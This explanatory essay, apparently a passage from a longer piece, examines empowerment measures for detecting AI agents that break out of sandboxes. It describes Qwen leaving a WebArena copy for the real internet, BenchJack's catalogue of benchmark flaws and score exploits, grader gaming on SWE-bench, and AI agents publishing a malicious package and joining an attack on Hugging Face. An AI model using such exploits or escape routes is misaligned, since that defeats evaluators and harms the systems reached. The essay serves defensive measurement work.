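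When every action has one certain outcome, E is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Suppose a program reads a language model's replies, and its designers intended four of them to move a letter on a grid. The four moves have different outcomes, so E is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If other replies reach a hidden interface with twelve more outcomes, E is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

An agent with four buttons has at most 2 bits of empowerment over a single step, whatever the buttons do. Over two steps, it has 16 possible sequences. If the buttons move it up, down, left and right from the middle of an empty grid, these sequences lead to only nine different cells, because going up and then left ends in the same place as going left and then up. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the order of the moves also changed something hidden in memory, all 16 sequences could have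 different outcomes, which would raise its empowerment to 4 bits.

### One exit among a hundred actions

Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. They measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms, so that one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the agent chooses among its actions with equal probability, the mutual information is

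−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

The paper gives a value of about 0.05, which is close to zero, as if the agent had almost no influence. But the agent's empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the maximum comes from choosing the odd action half the time. The number of redundant actions doesn't affect this result, because the agent can still bring about two different states.

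This makes empowerment well suited to rare exits, since very few of the commands an agent could type lead out of a sandbox. With one exit among a million actions, equal choice gives about 0.000015 nats, while empowerment is still 0.69 nats. The gap between the two measures can also grow when they look more steps ahead. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions, and a wrong choice takes it to a dead end. One step ahead, both measures give two outcomes. Five steps ahead, most of the 32 possible sequences end in the dead end, so equal choice gives the equivalent of only 1.14 outcomes, while empowerment still gives two.

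To find the maximum, Jung and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities and calculates for each action

d(a) = sum over all y of p(y | a) × ln [p(y | a) / p(y)]

which is large if the action has unusual outcomes. It then multiplies the action's probability by e^d(a), rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats the process until the result settles. With the 100 actions, one round is enough. For the odd action, d is ln 100, so its weight goes from 0.01 to 1. For the others, d is ln (1/0.99), so their combined weight goes from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half.

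The algorithm needs p(y | a) for every action, including the exit, so whoever supplies these probabilities must already know about the exit. Jung and colleagues also show how to estimate them from observed behaviour, but such data contain nothing about an exit that no agent has used. Exact calculation is also practical only for small worlds and short horizons, because an agent choosing among four moves at each of 100 steps has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences.

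The logarithm can also make an important exit look trivial. If a sandbox has 1,000 ordinary outcomes and one exit, the exit adds only

log₂ 1,001 − log₂ 1,000 ≈ 0.0014 bits

It adds much more if the calculation looks far enough ahead to include what the agent can do outside. Jung and colleagues show this on a small scale with a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. When the calculation looks three steps ahead, the taxi's empowerment varies between 1.55 and 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 outcomes. It rises near a waiting passenger, even though nothing in the calculation marks passengers as important, because the pick-up action has an effect only there.

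### Estimating achieved reach from transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure achieved reach, using text records of what an agent observed and did. Their *effective empowerment* is the average of

log [P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\* | o)]

where o is what the agent observes now, a is the action it takes, and o\* is what it observes some random number of steps later. The average covers the agent's own runs, so the formula leaves out the search for the best way of choosing actions.

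These probabilities are impossible to count directly, because the same situation can have many descriptions. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, estimates the ratio as follows:

1. Collect many runs, and draw from them sets of three texts: an observation, the action that followed it, and a later observation.
2. Convert each text into a short list of numbers, using a language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
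3. Train a network to recognise the true later observation among others from different runs. Do this once with only the current observation as a clue, and once with the action as well.
4. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the difference over all the runs.

If the action doesn't help to predict what comes later, the difference is close to zero.

Song and colleagues checked the method in two small worlds where they could calculate the true values: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The estimates put the states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent shut in by immovable boxes had very low empowerment, much lower than an agent that could push the boxes.

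It's less clear how well the method handles varied language. When a language model reworded the descriptions, direct counting failed, but EELMA's typical error was only 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 in the Tower of Hanoi. But for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, an appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295. That is 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13 unless the two calculations weighted the states differently.

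Song and colleagues also compared the reach that language models achieved with the most any agent could achieve in each world, which they calculated using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the models fell further below that maximum. When they removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid was unchanged.

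In a more realistic test, GPT-4o had to log in to the administration pages of a simulated online shop before it could do its tasks. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The score can be negative because EELMA only approximates empowerment, which is never negative itself. Nobody had specified in advance that logging in was important, so Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA to detect when agents gain control over more of a system.

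That seems promising, but the login was part of the task, and the prompt told the agent where to find the password. A stolen password would presumably raise the score just as much, so the score can show that an agent gained access but not whether it had permission. EELMA also learned from runs that included 137 successful logins. It would have far fewer examples to learn from if one agent in 10,000 found a way in.

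### The agent that left the test site

The online shop was part of WebArena, a test of web browsing that uses private copies of websites. In tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the copy in 43 of 106 runs (about 41 percent). No other model left even half as often. Most of Qwen's outside visits were to the real Reddit, and Song and colleagues attribute the behaviour to confusion between the two sites. Qwen did badly at the tasks, yet its effective empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3.

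Song and colleagues write in one place that the outside visits "artificially" inflate the estimate, and in another that they are "genuine but task-irrelevant control". The second description seems right, because the agent chose an address and a page from the real internet appeared. The high score is an error only if it is supposed to predict success at the task, which is how Song and colleagues wanted to use it. For someone looking for breakouts, it is much closer to the signal they need.

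But the score alone would not have been enough to detect the breakout. Qwen's score was unremarkable except when compared with its poor results, and the researchers had to look at the addresses it had visited to find the explanation. About a fifth of the outside visits were to blank pages, which hardly count as reach.

An agent can also score high without reaching anything. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen model on τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customer service requests. None of the three models passed more than 7 percent of the retail tasks, but the smaller ones had higher effective empowerment on these tasks because they made up many invalid tool calls. The calls produced many different error messages, which EELMA counted as different outcomes. So an agent that gets on to the internet and one that only collects error messages could get the same score.

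### Weird machines

Researchers can also examine the environment without running an agent in it. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien treats a program as an imitation of a simpler machine that its designer had in mind. That machine has a definite set of states and rules for moving between them. The computer running the program has many more states. Dullien calls a state *sane* if it corresponds to a state of the intended machine, *transitory* if it occurs briefly on the way from one sane state to another, and *weird* otherwise. In the notation used earlier, f(x) is a board the designers would recognise only if x is sane.

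A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state, in which the program keeps applying its usual steps to a state they were not meant for. Whoever supplies the input may be able to steer the program through a series of these states, so that ordinary inputs become instructions for a computer nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. In Super Mario, for example, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code through ordinary game actions. Nobody knows in advance how many weird states a user can reach, because that depends on how the programmer wrote the code and on which weird state the error first produces.

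Dullien demonstrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets and gives each one to anyone who submits its password. He wrote two versions of the program and imagined an attacker who can change a single bit of its stored data at any moment. One version uses linked lists, in which each entry stores the location of the next. Changing one of these locations makes the program misread its memory, and the attacker can get someone else's secret.

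The other version keeps everything in a plain table and searches it from the top. Dullien proves that changing a bit gives the attacker no significant advantage against this version. An attacker who couldn't change a bit could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra steps. Since there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, 10,000 guesses would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

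We can therefore prove that certain routes don't exist. But this proof required exact definitions of the intended machine and of what the attacker must not achieve, and it assumed an attacker who could change only one bit. The program was only 45 lines long. Dullien considers such proofs "supremely difficult" for complex systems, and he cites several flaws that many experts wrongly believed attackers could not use.

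The theory also does not cover breakouts in which every program works correctly. When a coding agent finds a bug's fix in a project's history, Git is not in a weird state, because it is designed to store old and new versions. The mistake was giving the agent a copy of the project that contained the fix, which could not have been found by proving anything about Git.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

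Searching for openings is more practical than proving their absence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and where material from a tested model reaches the evaluator. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw:

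| Kind of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The tested model and the evaluator share an environment |
| Answers supplied with the test | The model can find the solutions |
| Running untrusted code | The evaluator executes what the model submits |
| Persuadable judge | A language model that grades answers may follow instructions in them |
| Weak matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words |
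| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer doesn't check what it is supposed to check |
| Trusting altered output | The evaluator relies on results the model could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The model has powers the task doesn't require |

Finally, the agent tries to build a method that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The agent has to run the benchmark the official way, and the method may use only information and actions a tested model would have.

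Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks containing more than 8,600 tasks. It reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much an agent's actions can reach. One flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score, while dozens of single-task flaws may barely change the score an agent can get.

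The results for SWE-bench Verified show how far achieved reach can fall short of available reach. BenchJack could pass nearly all of the benchmark's 500 tasks by cheating. CAISI detected successful grader gaming in only 0.2 percent of the runs it searched, which used older models, so most of those models evidently did not find or use the available exploits. Their behaviour was therefore a very poor guide to the benchmark's security.

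Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the flaws. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it audited the repaired benchmarks. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair, that share was below 10 percent on these four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. The other benchmarks tended to have riskier designs, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, and repairs to the code were easy to get around.

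Wang and colleagues call the benchmarks that reached zero "unhackable", but a failed search cannot establish that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have overlooked the same weaknesses in both roles. An audit like this gives a lower bound on what an agent's actions can reach. Sandbox-escape benchmarks instead test whether a model can get out of containers with deliberately added weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview has already saturated one such benchmark, by Marchand and colleagues.

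### What counts as an outcome

All these measures depend on which outcomes one chooses to distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The outcome is the same if one considers only the visible page, but different if one includes how the movement feels.

If the only outcomes are the states on the designers' own list, no measure can detect a breakout that leaves those states looking normal. Take the hidden interface with twelve extra outcomes, and suppose that each of the 16 resulting machine states looks like one of the four expected boards. Someone who records only the board will find four outcomes and 2 bits, exactly as if the interface did not exist. In general, if s = f(x), then

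I(A; s) ≤ I(A; x)

because discarding details of a state can't add information about the actions that produced it.

The number of possible sensor readings also limits how high an agent's empowerment can be. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent had a sensor with 16 possible readings, so its empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits. When they let it make longer jumps, it reached that limit at all six positions they tested, and no further increase in its abilities could have raised the figure.

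Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, this control adds nothing to your empowerment. This is a serious omission in a safety measure. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, 15 real systems installed it, but a measure based on the agent's observations would include only the effects the agent saw. However, an agent may observe things that its designers left off their list, which is how EELMA registered Qwen's visits to the real internet.

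Recording the full state of the machine doesn't solve the problem. A harness normally logs every action, so any two different sequences of actions leave the machine in different states because their logs differ. Ten attempted moves in four directions on a grid would then always give log₂ 4¹⁰ = 20 bits, even if walls kept the agent from moving.

### What a usable measure would need

A usable measure needs a record that covers more than the designers pictured but less than the full state. For an agent working on a computer, the record might include which files changed, which other machines the agent contacted, what permissions it gained, and whether its score changed for any reason other than the work it submitted. It should ignore routine differences such as log entries and the time of day. The program keeping the record would also have to be out of the agent's reach.

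Let z be this record, and suppose it contains enough to work out the board s. For any fixed way of choosing actions,

I(A; z) = I(A; s) + I(A; z | s)

The last term is the agent's influence on things the board doesn't show. It is 4 − 2 = 2 bits if each of the four boards conceals four equally likely outcomes of the hidden interface, and zero if the agent's actions affect only the board. This term is a better indicator of a breakout than total empowerment, which also rises when an agent gets better at its assigned task.

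Choosing what to record in z takes judgement, and in a rich domain no record will cover everything that matters. Dullien's definition of weird states suggests a way to rely less on foresight. Builders could list the changes the designed actions are supposed to make and treat every other change as out of bounds. This would catch effects nobody predicted, as long as they happened somewhere the record covered. It would also raise false alarms, since ordinary software changes many files that nobody thinks to list.

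The measure would also need data on rare routes outside the intended actions, which seldom appear in ordinary runs. A tool like BenchJack could search for these routes, and researchers could include the ones it found when calculating available reach. They could check the calculation by planting a route with a known number of extra outcomes, such as an interface that allows exactly twelve, and seeing whether the estimate rose by the right amount. Song and colleagues used grids and puzzles to test whether EELMA could measure ordinary options, but these environments had no hidden ones.

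Even an accurate figure in bits would not measure harm. An agent that can write any one of 16 harmless files has 4 bits of empowerment, and so does one that can shut down any one of 16 hospital computers. Builders would have to decide separately which outcomes are serious.

Song and colleagues add that empowerment doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe and do. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent posted a way to read the company's files, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. A record of that agent's own actions might show little more than a new message in OpenAI's package store.
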